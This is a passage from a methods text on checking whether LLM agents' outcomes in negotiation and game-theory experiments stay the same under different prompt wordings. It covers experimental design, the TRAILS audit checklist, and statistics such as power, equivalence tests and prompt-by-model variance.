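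In the third game, agents exchanged two kinds of resources, trading about 16 units on average in English and nearly 19 in the other languages. The players' combined payoff was 60 in every language. By the study's own measure, the extra trading moved resources between the players without creating additional value, though Sinha and colleagues describe it as richer exploration.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the exact sentence that set the language, by repeating the ultimatum game with two paraphrases of that sentence and a version of it in the target language. The pattern stayed much the same. Acceptance rates remained lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, where they ranged from 91.9% to 93.3%, and Punjabi always had the lowest opening offers.

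One measure, the proposer's win rate in Punjabi, did change with the paraphrase. It was 70.8% with one version and between 52.2% and 56.7% with the others. A proposer wins by ending up with more than the responder, so lowering an offer from 50 to 49 turns a draw into a win. A measure with a threshold like this can change sharply when the offers hardly change. The offers or shares themselves are a better measure of how much a paraphrase changed the bargaining.

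These tests cover a model that receives English instructions and bargains in another language. Even the version with a translated sentence kept the rest of the prompt in English. A company in Gujarat might write the whole prompt in Gujarati, including the rules and the payoffs. Using such a prompt would better test how the company's agents would bargain, but researchers would need to check more carefully that the translation left the payoffs unchanged.

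### Whether a story about friends is information

A change of behaviour in these experiments is not necessarily a mistake. A person who learns that the other player is a friend may reasonably choose differently. Human players also respond to how a game is described. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

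One way a story about friends can justify cooperation is by changing what a player expects the other to do. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters might get 4 each if both go after the stag, while a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0 and anyone who hunts hares gets 3. Going after the stag has an expected payoff of 4p, where p is the chance that the other hunter does the same, so it is the better choice only if p is above 75%. If the word "friend" raises a hunter's estimate of p from 70% to 80%, it becomes rational to switch to the stag.

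Friends may also care about each other's results. Suppose a player values each point that goes to a friend at w of its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting against one is worth 5, so cooperation is better if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperation is better if w is above 1/4. A player with a w of 0.7 should therefore cooperate whatever the other player does, even though the stated points haven't changed.

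Expectations about the other player could explain why GPT-4's cooperation rose from 82% to 100% in the stag hunt, but not why it rose from 0% to 99% in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. Concern for the friend could explain the second rise, as could an unstated assumption that the friends will meet again. The model may also have continued a story about friends the way such stories usually go.

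An experimenter can separate these possibilities by stating in the prompt what the story leaves open. The prompt could keep the story about friends but specify that the agent's only goal is to earn points for itself, that the players will never meet again and that the other player has already chosen to defect. If the agent still cooperates more often than in the business story, its stated goal doesn't justify the difference. If the difference disappears, the agent was probably responding to something it had inferred from the story.

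Even if it makes sense for the response to change with the story, a result from one story may not apply to others. A researcher who runs only the business version might report that GPT-4 always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, but the friends version shows that this isn't true in general.

The objection also applies to some of the changes in these experiments much more than to others.

| Change | What the agent could learn from it | Does the objection apply? |
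|---|---|---|
| Business meeting or friends | How the other player may act, whether its gains matter, whether they will meet again | Yes |
| "Exploit" instead of "defect" | That the other player may see the move as unfair | Partly |
| Story removed, only numbers left | That there are no consequences for anyone else | Yes |
| Another language | Who the other side may be and how it expects to bargain | Partly |
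| Order of the options | Which option a partner with the same list may choose | Only if the players need to match |
| Letters A and B swapped | Nothing about the other player | No, unless the players need to match |
| Prose, bullets or table | Nothing about the other player | No |

Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction in TRAILS, their scheme for checking simulations. They treat the story and the names of the moves as conditions that can reasonably influence people, so GPT-5.2's 19-point response to the moral version limits where a claim about cooperation holds. They do not treat the format of the persona as such a condition.

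GPT-5.2 cooperated about as often when the persona was in a table as when it was in prose, even though the table contained the same words as the bullets. This weakens the strongest argument that the format gave the agent information about its own goal, which is that the bullets made competing more prominent. Any such information would have to come from the bullets themselves or from the absence of row labels, and neither gives a negotiator a reason to stop cooperating.

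## Designing a prompt-robustness check

A role label, a line of advice or a few bullet points can change how a negotiation ends, and nobody can test every possible wording. A robustness check tests whether one claim holds across a limited set of prompts, which the experimenter chooses before the games begin.

### Stating the claim

The claim determines what has to vary.

| Type of claim | Example | What to vary |
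|---|---|---|
| Outcome under one deployment prompt | "Our purchasing agent gets 55% of the surplus" | Products, price limits and counterparts, with the prompt fixed |
| Average over a set of prompts | "This model gets 55% as a buyer when ordinary users write its prompts" | The prompts as well |
| Ranking of models | "Model X buys better than model Y" | The prompts as well, with both models getting the same ones and facing the same sellers |

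Suppose a new wording lowers model X's buyer share from 60% to 50% and model Y's from 55% to 45%. X still ranks first, but a claim about either model's average share would need revising. A firm that uses only one prompt can ignore changes in ranking and average share unless it edits that prompt.

The experimenter also has to decide how much change would refute the claim. The same data can support "the buyer gets more than half" and refute "the buyer gets 55%, give or take 3 points." On a surplus of $40, three points are worth $1.20 per deal, which matters more to a firm with thousands of suppliers than to someone selling one bicycle.

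Claims about averages and rankings need a rule for which prompts they cover, such as "English prompts of up to 300 words that state the agent's side, price limit, goal and permitted moves, and give no bargaining advice". Prompts with advice would then need a separate check. An average also needs weights that reflect how users write prompts. If half of the test prompts are long but most users write two sentences, an unweighted average is misleading.

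### Writing the variants

An experimenter can write the variants by hand, assemble them from a template or ask another model to write them.

Writing the prompt versions by hand gives the most control over each sentence, but it is slow, and the versions all reflect the writer's habits. A writer who expects a certain result may also make one version more persuasive without noticing.

Building prompts from templates keeps the facts constant while the wording changes. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether agents play more steadily if they can exchange a short message before each move. They built every system prompt from one of six stories, one of two sets of communication rules, one of four payoff descriptions and a common ending. These 13 blocks produce 48 prompts, and the payoffs can't change by accident when the story does.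 But the prompts also share a structure, so a model that reacts badly to the common ending will do so in all 48.

A language model can write hundreds of variants with little effort and more variety. It can also drop a rule or add a phrase like "aim for a fair deal", so someone has to check every variant. If the model that writes the variants is also in the experiment, it may have an advantage with text in its own style. Using a model from a different developer to write them reduces this risk.

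Lorè and colleagues used only templates, so their results can't show whether another method would have found more sensitivity. A sensible compromise is to keep the facts in a fixed block, have a model draft the rest, and have a person edit the drafts. For a claim about ordinary users, prompts collected from those users are better evidence than prompts produced by any of these methods.

### Checking that the variants are equivalent

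The first check uses a list of the agent's goal and the facts that define the game, such as the price limits, permitted moves and number of rounds. Someone who has not seen the original prompt should be able to fill in the same list from every variant.

Such a list would have shown two differences between the three descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma that Ye and colleagues compared. Only the standard version names the game, and the name may lead a model to draw on published advice about how to play it. Part of GPT-5.2's 19-point response to the moral version could therefore come from the missing name. The risk version also gives the goal as "maximize total payoff", while the other two use "your total points". Taken literally, "total payoff" could include the opponent's points.

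Two prompts can pass this check and still give different hints about how the other side will play. In all six stories by Lorè and colleagues, points are the only measure of performance, the other side also wants points, and nobody knows when the game will end. This rules out several reasons for cooperating that a story normally leaves open. But the story about friends mentions shared activities "that need coordination", while the business story describes a firm competing for market share.

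Readers who don't know the experiment's purpose can test for such hints. For example, 20 readers might each see two variants in random order and say which one calls for tougher bargaining. If the variants were equally tough, 15 or more readers would pick the same one only about 4% of the time. Agreement that strong is a good reason to rewrite one of the variants.

The third check is to ask the agents questions about the rules, such as "What do you earn if there is no deal?" If an agent answers before it plays, the question may prompt a calculation it would not otherwise have made. Yao and colleagues asked their question after each hold-up game, and in the games between two agents every answer was correct. An experimenter could also question a separate copy of the agent that never plays, which allows more questions without affecting any game.

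### Choosing what to combine

Crossing factors means testing every combination of their versions. Five factors with two versions each give 32 combinations, while a baseline plus one change at a time requires only six. The smaller design works if each change has the same effect whichever versions of the other factors are used. It would miss the effect of a professional title if, say, the title made only one model's sellers tougher and the experimenter tested it only on the other model.

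The design should therefore cross the factors in the claim. For a ranking, those are the models, the prompts and both roles, because the ranking may differ between buyers and sellers. Factors of less interest can rotate across scenarios. Yao and colleagues alternated two wordings and two sets of payoffs across 96 business scenarios, so each of the four combinations covered 24 scenarios. This let them check whether the wording mattered without playing more games. But no scenario appeared in both wordings, so a wording that mattered only for certain products would be hard to spot.

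In half of the games, the check should also swap the names of the moves, the order in which the prompt lists them, and who makes the first offer. The first two swaps should make no difference in a price negotiation. Who makes the first offer can legitimately affect the price, so the results should show buyer-first and seller-first games separately as well as together.

### Choosing the counterpart

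A prompt effect can be invisible in self-play, as it was when GPT-5.2's persona changed from prose to a table. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier position paper by the same team, reports that against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with its persona in a table than in prose. Cooperating against this program earns 3 points per round and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest gap possible. GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in almost every round with the prose and defected in almost every round with the table.

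Testing against a fixed program also has a weakness, because a program that ignores the agent's messages won't react if a prompt makes the agent more persuasive. A check should therefore test the agent both in self-play and against a fixed program, and describe the counterpart in the same words each time.

A robustness check can also replay finished games. Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from games with messages, changed only the text immediately before each one, and recorded the model's probability of choosing each possible move. As a control, they also tried four irrelevant sentences, beginning "The sky is blue". The real message lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's expected rate of switching moves by 12.9 percentage points, and the irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon 3 7B, the reductions were 4.4 and 4.8. Without the control, a reader might have attributed the whole effect to what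 the messages said. Replay shows only the immediate effect, though, because the new text can't affect the rest of the game.

The experimenter must also decide whether to change one side's prompt or both. Changing one side's prompt shows what a firm gains by editing its own agent, and a simple version of this test has the agent bargain against a program. Changing both shows what happens if everyone adopts the same template, but opposite effects on the two sides may cancel out in the price.

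### Settling the rules before the first game

Yao and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, prompts, code and planned analyses before collecting data for each of their five experiments, and labelled any later analysis as additional. This prevents an experimenter from dropping the variants that undermine a result.

The plan should name the exact version of each model and its sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely replies. Suppose an agent can only accept or refuse an offer, and a rewording raises its chance of accepting from 50% to 55% at a temperature of 1. The same rewording would raise the chance to 56% at a temperature of 0.8, which Lorè and colleagues used, and to 66% at 0.3, which Ye and colleagues usually used. A low temperature can therefore make a model look more sensitive to its prompt in close decisions. The best temperature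 for the check is the one the deployed agent will use.

The plan also has to cover replies that the program can't read. Yao and colleagues asked once for a corrected reply, then scored any remaining failure by a fixed rule. Claude Haiku 5.5's provider returned a refusal in 3 of the 96 investment problems in every condition, and they scored each refusal as a loss of the whole possible payoff. With the helpful sentence about the seller in its prompt, Haiku lost 5.1 on average, and 3.3 of that came from these refusals. Yao and colleagues reported the losses from refusals separately, so readers can see that most of the loss didn't reflect how well Haiku bargained.

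### Deciding how much to check with TRAILS

TRAILS, the checklist by Ye and colleagues, stands for Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations. It separates design changes, which alter the simulated system, from representation changes, which alter how the same system is presented to the model. Design changes have three levels.

| Part of TRAILS | What it covers | Example from a price negotiation |
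|---|---|---|
| Design: agent | The model, its settings, goals, reasoning and memory | A newer version of the model |
| Design: interaction | Who may act, when and how, and any outside intervention | A mediator who suggests prices |
| Design: system | The environment and the number and mix of agents | A buyer who can choose among five sellers |
| Representation | Format, order of instructions, wording, presentation of the history, and how the exchange starts | Bullets instead of prose |

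Some of the representation changes that Ye and colleagues list may not preserve the payoffs in a bargaining game. Their list includes changing who speaks first and showing only the last three turns of the history. Making the first offer can be worth money, and an agent that can't see the early offers has less information. In a bargaining experiment, both therefore count as changes to the game's design.

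The Social Simulation Audit Card turns the list into a procedure. The researcher states the claim, assigns each possible change to a part of TRAILS, records the planned changes and the test the claim must pass, reports the results, and then limits the claim to what the results support. The researcher also decides whether each change is relevant, meaning it matches a real condition that could matter to the people or markets in the claim. The card has four possible verdicts.

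| Verdict | Meaning | Example for "buyers get more than half" |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The claim passes in every condition tested, with enough coverage and precision | It holds for all prompts and both opening players |
| Scope-limited | It holds only under some relevant conditions | It holds only when the buyer opens |
| Implementation-sensitive | An irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion | It holds for prose but not for bullets |
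| Inconclusive | The evidence is too thin or too imprecise | Ten games per prompt gave shares from 20% to 80% |

The person defending a claim should not decide which factors are relevant, or how much tolerance to allow, after seeing the results, because either decision can change the verdict. Ye and colleagues judged the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably to be implementation-sensitive because of the persona format. But they had not set a tolerance, so they left open whether a 6-point effect from the format of the game history also counted against the claim. They also tested whether their simulated social network formed an echo chamber, but called the result inconclusive because they had no threshold for how much clustering counts as one.

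The amount of checking a study needs depends on the strength of its claim. In the position paper, Ye and colleagues say exploratory work only has to show that a pattern doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why something happens, such as "buyers win because they anchor", also needs checks of the agents' memory, the rules of interaction and the measurements. Claims that could guide a policy or an intervention need the most checking. Higher stakes and more open-ended simulations also call for more. A price negotiation with stated payoffs gives the experimenter fewer choices to check than a simulated social network does.

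Critics may object that such audits cost too much, especially for small laboratories. Ye and colleagues answer that researchers can concentrate on the factors most likely to affect the claim and list the ones they left out. For example, they suggest that a claim about stable cooperation needs a check of persona format more than a check of history format. But their own results suggest that the important factors are hard to predict. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing the history format made more difference than renaming the moves, although either effect could be chance. Choosing factors with a small pilot that covers many of them is safer than relying on intuition.

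Audits can also find effects that don't replicate. In the position paper, GPT-5.2's agents interacted more with users who shared their opinion when each simulated social-media user saw ten posts instead of five. Their preference for such users rose from 0.247 to 0.277, where 0 means no preference. In the team's later paper, the same change had an effect of 0.001. By contrast, changing the persona from prose to bullets reduced cooperation by 76 points in the first paper and 75 in the second. The first paper did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, so a small effect that barely reached significance was likely to be partly luck. The best way to test such an effect is to run a new batch of games.

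### A complete design for a price negotiation

Suppose an experimenter wants to test the claim that model X is a better buyer than model Y. The models negotiate over ten items. One item costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, so the surplus is 40. The surplus on the others ranges from 20 to 60. Each side is given only its own limit, and the agents have ten rounds to agree.

| Factor | Versions |
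|---|---|
| Models | 4 pairings: X buys from X, X from Y, Y from X, Y from Y |
| Role text | 2: the side alone, or with "You are an experienced purchasing manager" for buyers and "sales manager" for sellers |
| Paraphrase of the remaining text | 5 |
| Order of the labels for the moves | 2: "accept, counteroffer, leave" or the reverse |

Crossing all four factors gives 4 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 80 cells. In each cell, the agents negotiate over every item twice, once with the buyer opening and once with the seller. That makes 20 games per cell and 1,600 in total. Whether 20 is enough depends on how much the results vary.

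Both agents in a game receive the same role-text version, paraphrase and label order. If the two sides' prompts varied independently, each side would have 20 possible prompts, and the design would need 20 × 20 × 4 = 1,600 cells, or 32,000 games.

The experimenter then runs each model in each role against a program that starts from a fixed price and concedes the same amount every round. This adds another 80 cells and 1,600 games in which only one side's prompt changes. If each agent writes four replies per game, the models will write 12,800 replies in the first set of games and 6,400 in the second.

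The crossed design uses every game in several comparisons. The numbers below are for the 1,600 games between models.

| Comparison | Games on each side |
|---|---|
| One role text against the other | 800 |
| One label order against the other | 800 |
| Buyer opens against seller opens | 800 |
| One pairing against another | 400 |
| One paraphrase against another | 320 |
| One role text against the other, within one pairing | 200 |

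A version that changes one factor at a time would use seven prompts: a baseline, one with different role text, four with other paraphrases and one with a different label order. Testing each prompt in four pairings, with 20 games per cell, would take 28 cells and 560 games. This would be adequate for a pilot, but it could not show whether the professional title matters only under certain paraphrases.

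Before the first game, the experimenter records what would support the claim. For example, X's average gain as a buyer must be at least 1 higher than Y's against the same sellers, under both role texts and with both opening players. Failed negotiations count as zero. If the order of X and Y reverses when only the paraphrase changes, the verdict is implementation-sensitive. If X leads only when the buyer opens, the claim is scope-limited. Even if X met the full criterion, the result would cover only English prose prompts, one kind of negotiation and these two models.

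### How a check goes wrong

A prompt variant may accidentally change the information agents receive. The experimenter can detect this when the list of facts differs between variants, or when agents answer a comprehension question correctly under one variant and wrongly under another. Agents given the faulty variant were playing a different game, so the experimenter has to rerun those sessions with a corrected prompt.

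Paraphrases can also be too alike to show whether results would hold under other wordings, as when five prompts differ in only a few synonyms. Ye and colleagues recommend testing several reasonable alternatives because two versions are weak evidence. The experimenter should also add one variant that ought to change the result, such as an instruction to settle quickly even at a slightly worse price. If the price doesn't change under that instruction either, the experiment probably can't detect the effects it was designed to measure.

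A prompt tuned on one model favours that model. Deng and colleagues, for instance, revised their seller's prompt until the agents respected the minimum price. Any model added later would be following instructions adjusted to the first model's mistakes. The sign of this bias is a model that leads under the original prompt but loses its lead under most paraphrases. To avoid it, the experimenter can tune the prompts on a model that will not take part, or spend the same effort tuning them for each model.

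Small effects are hard to see when an outcome occurs in 0% or 100% of games, as in the hold-up games of Yao and colleagues. Recording prices gives more information than recording only whether the agents made a deal, and a pilot can find items on which agents sometimes fail to agree. For models whose output probabilities are available, the replay method can detect a change from 0.03% to 0.2% that sampled games would miss.

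Extreme outcomes can also prevent a later decision from arising. Without a contract, no seller adapted the machine, so no buyer had to decide what to offer for an adapted one. Yao and colleagues therefore started separate buyer agents at that decision and told them that the seller had adapted the machine. The buyers offered at most $1,000 for a machine worth $22,000, which suggests that the sellers were right not to adapt it.

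Another test used an option price at which adapting would secure the sale but lose money. The agents could expect to earn nothing whether or not they signed, and in 39 of 48 games at least one side declined. The seller reached the decision in only 9 games, all with Claude Opus 5.5 selling, so the test doesn't show how GPT-6.1 Sol behaves as a seller. Counting the games that reach the decision of interest reveals this problem immediately.

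Unreadable replies can make a prompt appear to affect bargaining when it doesn't. Suppose agents would agree in 90% of games under either of two prompts, but unreadable replies spoil 2% of games under one prompt and 10% under the other. If the program records the spoiled games as failed negotiations, the agreement rates become 88% and 81%. Lorè and colleagues counted such errors by model and condition. Granite 3.3 8B had faulty output in 1 of 2,400 games without messages and 12 of 2,400 with them. The researchers excluded the faulty games, then repeated the analysis with them included, and none of their 96 comparisons gained or lost statistical significance.

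### Reporting what the check left out

Lorè and colleagues also give a good example of how to report a check that was not run. Their agents chose between moves called A and B for ten rounds. Without messages, the agents changed moves between rounds 63.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% with messages. Qwen was the extreme case, changing its move at every opportunity in 91.5% of its runs without messages. It might have had an unstable strategy, or it might have avoided repeating the last letter it wrote. Lorè and colleagues point out that telling these explanations apart would require presenting the earlier rounds differently, and that they did not do this.

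The 48 prompts cover each combination of story, game and communication rules once, so none swaps the labels A and B. In all four games, two players who both choose A earn more than two who both choose B. The messages raised the share of A choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, but some of that rise could come from a preference for the letter A.

The study's main measure treats an agent that stays with A the same as one that stays with B, but an agent that defaults to a preferred letter after reading a message would still switch less often. Swapping the letters in half of the games would have tested for this without adding any games.

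## Analysing the results: effect sizes, variation between prompts and changes of ranking

Suppose a buyer agent gets 55% of the surplus with one prompt and 50% with another. Two batches of games with the same prompt would also differ, so the analysis has to show whether a five-point difference is more than chance would produce. It also has to show whether the difference generalises to untested prompts.

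### How small a difference the games can show

The standard deviation, σ, measures how far single games typically fall from their average. The examples below use σ = 0.30 for buyer share, which is about what it would be if every split from 0% to 100% were equally likely. An experimenter should replace it with a figure from a pilot.

If each of two prompts gets n games, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). With 15 games per prompt this is 0.30 × √(2/15), or 11 percentage points. To have an 80% chance (the test's power) of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, a rule that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also uses. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. Fifteen games per prompt can therefore detect only differences of about 31 points.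 For a difference d, the number of games needed per prompt is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d².

Detecting a difference of 5 points requires about 565 games per prompt. The table applies the formula to the price negotiation designed earlier, which used the same 1,600 games for several comparisons.

| Comparison | Games on each side | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One cell against another | 20 | 27 points |
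| One role text against the other, within one pairing of models | 200 | 8.4 points |
| One paraphrase against another | 320 | 6.6 points |
| One role text against the other | 800 | 4.2 points |

An experiment that is too small also exaggerates the effects it finds. If the true difference is 5 points and each prompt gets 15 games, the result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 21 points.

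Fewer games are needed if they are paired, with each prompt tested on the same items and the same side opening. The experimenter can then subtract one prompt's result from the other's for each item, which removes the variation between items. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, about 283 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point difference.

### Counting games rather than turns

A negotiation with eight offers gives only one independent result, because each offer responds to earlier ones. If 15 such negotiations produce 120 offers, and any two offers from the same negotiation have a correlation of 0.6, the 120 offers carry about as much information as 23 independent ones (120 / (1 + 7 × 0.6)). An analysis that treats all 120 as independent underestimates the standard error by more than half.

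Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, avoided this mistake in a game with six players. Each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, or 20 per player, everyone loses their savings with a stated probability. The researchers had each of five models play against copies of itself, and averaged the six players' payments to get one number per game, so 20 games count as 20 observations even though they contain 1,200 payments.

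They compared prompts with a permutation test, which needs few assumptions. The test shuffles the prompt labels among the games thousands of times and counts how often the difference between prompts is at least as large as in the real data. If that happens in 1% of shuffles, the p-value is about 0.01.

Huynh and colleagues also ran the original prompt a second time, which shows how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. They asked the models some extra questions during this rerun, but in separate calls outside the game. Grok 4.20 paid 35.1 units on average in the first run and 35.6 in the second. Under one rewording it paid 20.6, and chance is unlikely to explain that drop.

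The rerun also cast doubt on a finding that had seemed reliable. In the first set of games, Grok paid 6.2 units more when the risk of catastrophe was 90% than when it was 10% (p = 0.009). The difference was similar at a temperature of zero, but fell to 1.9 units in the rerun and 1.0 under the rewording. Huynh and colleagues did not treat the difference as a stable response to risk.

A study that makes many comparisons is also more likely to find a small p-value by chance. Huynh and colleagues compared seven other conditions, including the rerun, with the original for each of five models, making 35 comparisons. Even if none of the changes had any effect, 35 independent tests would have an 83% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 35 = 0.0014. All the shifts the researchers highlighted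 have p-values below this stricter threshold.

At the corrected threshold of 0.0014, detecting a 5-point difference in buyer share takes about 1,170 games per prompt instead of 565. An experimenter can reduce this number by naming one or two main comparisons in advance and labelling the others exploratory. The power calculation should use the corrected threshold. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) did this for seven planned comparisons in a strategic game, but it assumed effects of 0.8 standard deviations. That would be 24 points of buyer share here, and many prompt effects that matter to a firm are smaller.

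### Showing that a result is stable

A non-significant difference doesn't show that a prompt change had no effect. With 15 games per prompt, a true difference of 20 points would usually go undetected. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that developers shrink to save computing power and then describe as nearly unchanged. It proposes an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

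To test whether two prompts are equivalent, the experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless. The standard procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above the margin and one to reject a difference below its negative. In practice, the experimenter checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Suppose two prompts with 800 games each differ by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.5. The 90% interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5 points, so the prompts count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3.

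Showing that two prompts are equivalent takes roughly as many games as detecting a difference between them. If two prompts truly give the same buyer share, an 80% chance of showing that they agree within 5 points requires about 617 games per prompt. A margin of 3 points requires about 1,700 per prompt.

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) combines an ordinary significance test with an equivalence test, which gives four possible verdicts. Huynh and colleagues did not run equivalence tests, but their intervals include an example of each verdict. The table uses a margin of 2 units, the minimum size they required to highlight a shift.

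| Model and rewording | Change in payment | 95% interval | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, second rewording | −14.5 | −16.5 to −12.3 | Below 0.001 | Sensitive |
| Qwen3-235B, first rewording | +1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Below 0.001 | Sensitive, but within the margin |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, first rewording | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.1 | 1.00 | Stable |
| Grok 4.20, first rewording | −3.2 | −6.4 to −0.3 | 0.051 | Inconclusive |

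Someone who looked only at p-values would report that the first rewording affected Qwen and not Grok. Qwen's change was tiny, however, and Grok's could be as large as 6.4 units, nearly a third of an equal share. (Grok's interval excludes zero although its p-value is just above 0.05, because the two come from different methods. A conclusion shouldn't depend on which one the researcher prefers.)

Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin on grounds other than the data being tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the smallest margin that each of its results would pass, and warns that these figures only rule out larger effects. They don't establish equivalence, because anyone can find a margin wide enough to pass. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of translation quality, used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that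 was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. For a bargaining agent, it is better to base the margin on money. If a firm wouldn't rewrite its prompt to gain 50 cents per deal, 50 cents is a reasonable margin.

A Bayes factor is another way to weigh evidence for "no difference". *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, compared people with a language model in a hiring scenario and found a small, non-significant gap. The data were 3.1 times as likely if the two were equal as if they differed systematically, which is moderate evidence for no difference. This Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the analyst expected beforehand, so that expectation needs to be justified in advance, just like an equivalence margin.

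### Separating the model from the prompt

When several models play under several prompts, the result of each game can be written as a sum:

buyer share = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + noise.

Suppose model X bargains under a bulleted prompt and gets 67% of the surplus in one game.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | Average over all models and prompts | 50 |
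| Model effect | How much better X does than the average model, over all prompts | +4 |
| Prompt effect | How much the bulleted prompt changes the result for the average model | −3 |
| Interaction | How much further it changes the result for X in particular | −6 |
| Noise | What happened in this game and not in others like it | +22 |

Repeating games under the same prompt would average out the noise but still leave X at 45%, even though X averages 54% across prompts.

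If every model gets the same prompts, any effect a prompt has on all models equally cancels out when the experimenter compares them. Rankings change from one prompt to another because of the interaction between prompt and model, which remains in the comparison because a prompt can affect some models more than others.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, fitted this equation to data from a task outside bargaining. They asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each combination of model and prompt 100 times. For the originality of the ideas, the model accounted for 41% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the prompt for 36%, the interaction between them for 12% and noise for 11%.

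Repeated runs are needed to separate the interaction from the noise. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested models on standard question sets with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and similar changes. They attribute up to half of the variance in a model's performance to the prompt, but they describe the prompt's share as an upper limit that includes sampling noise because they ran each question only once under each version.

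An experimenter who repeats the game with each prompt can subtract the noise from the variation between prompts. Suppose one model's average buyer share varies between 20 prompts with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, and each average comes from 20 games. If single games have a standard deviation of 30 points, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 30 / √20 = 6.7 points in the averages. The prompts therefore account for a standard deviation of √(10.4² − 6.7²), or about 8 points. This figure combines the prompt effect with the interaction between prompt and model, and separating them requires results from several models.

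### Why more prompts are better than more games

Let σ_I be the standard deviation of the interaction, P the number of prompts and n the number of games per prompt. When all models share the same prompts, the standard error of a model's score relative to the others is roughly

√(σ_I² / P + σ² / (P × n)).

More games per prompt reduce only the second part, while more prompts reduce both. The table shows different ways to divide 400 games per model, with σ_I = 0.08 and σ = 0.30.

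| Prompts | Games per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8.1 points |
| 4 | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 40 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 20 | 2.3 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1.6 points |

With a single prompt, even a million games would leave a standard error of 8 points. Playing one game on each of 400 prompts would give the most precise estimate, but someone would have to write and check 400 prompts, and the experimenter could no longer separate interaction from noise. Twenty prompts give most of the gain in precision. To report a model's average buyer share, rather than its position relative to other models, the experimenter has to add the variance of the prompt effect, also divided by P.

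A researcher who runs 400 games on one prompt will usually report a 95% interval that accounts only for random variation between games, about 2.9 points either way. In this example, that interval would contain the model's true average over prompts only 28% of the time. Running more games on the same prompt would narrow the interval and make it miss that average more often.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in real data. The study used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and had language models judge the same answers. The 95% intervals based on one judging model and one prompt worked reasonably well for 100 comparisons, but for 2,000 comparisons they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

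The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample from the set the claim covers. From twenty paraphrases of one person's prompt, we can learn a lot about that prompt but little about prompts other people would write. If the experimenter chose the prompts because they seemed extreme, the estimated variation will be too large. The 48 prompts that Lorè and colleagues assembled from shared blocks are not independent, so they provide less information than 48 independent prompts would.

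Messing treats prompts as a sample but models as fixed, because researchers usually want to know about the particular models they tested, not models in general.

More prompts don't always help this much. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, Messing found that accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The questions differed far more than the prompts did, so a fixed budget was better spent on adding questions until all of them had been used. In a bargaining experiment, a pilot with a few prompts and a few items, and at least two games per combination, can show whether to add more prompts or more items.

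### Why a share of variance is hard to compare

A result such as "the prompt explains 36% of the variance" depends on which prompts the researcher included. Haase and colleagues got that figure from ten prompts, which ranged from slight rewordings of a basic prompt to one that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. The slight rewordings scored about the same as the basic prompt, so nearly all of the 36% must come from the more ambitious prompts. A study with only the rewordings would have reported a much smaller share for the same models and task.

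The share of variance that the prompt explains also depends on the outcome measured. In the same responses, the prompt explained only 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced.

A single faulty prompt can greatly inflate the share of variance attributed to prompts. In Messing's MMLU analysis, the prompt-related terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the final estimate. He had excluded a fifth prompt because it did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving an answer. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

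The same caution applies to any factor that an experimenter sets. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience values account for 90% of the explained variation, but a narrower range of values would have given a lower percentage. Studies are easier to compare when they report a standard deviation in percentage points of buyer share, along with the prompts themselves.

### When the ranking changes

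Suppose models X and Y buy from the same sellers under four prompts, and each model plays 200 games per prompt. The table gives invented numbers for each model's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

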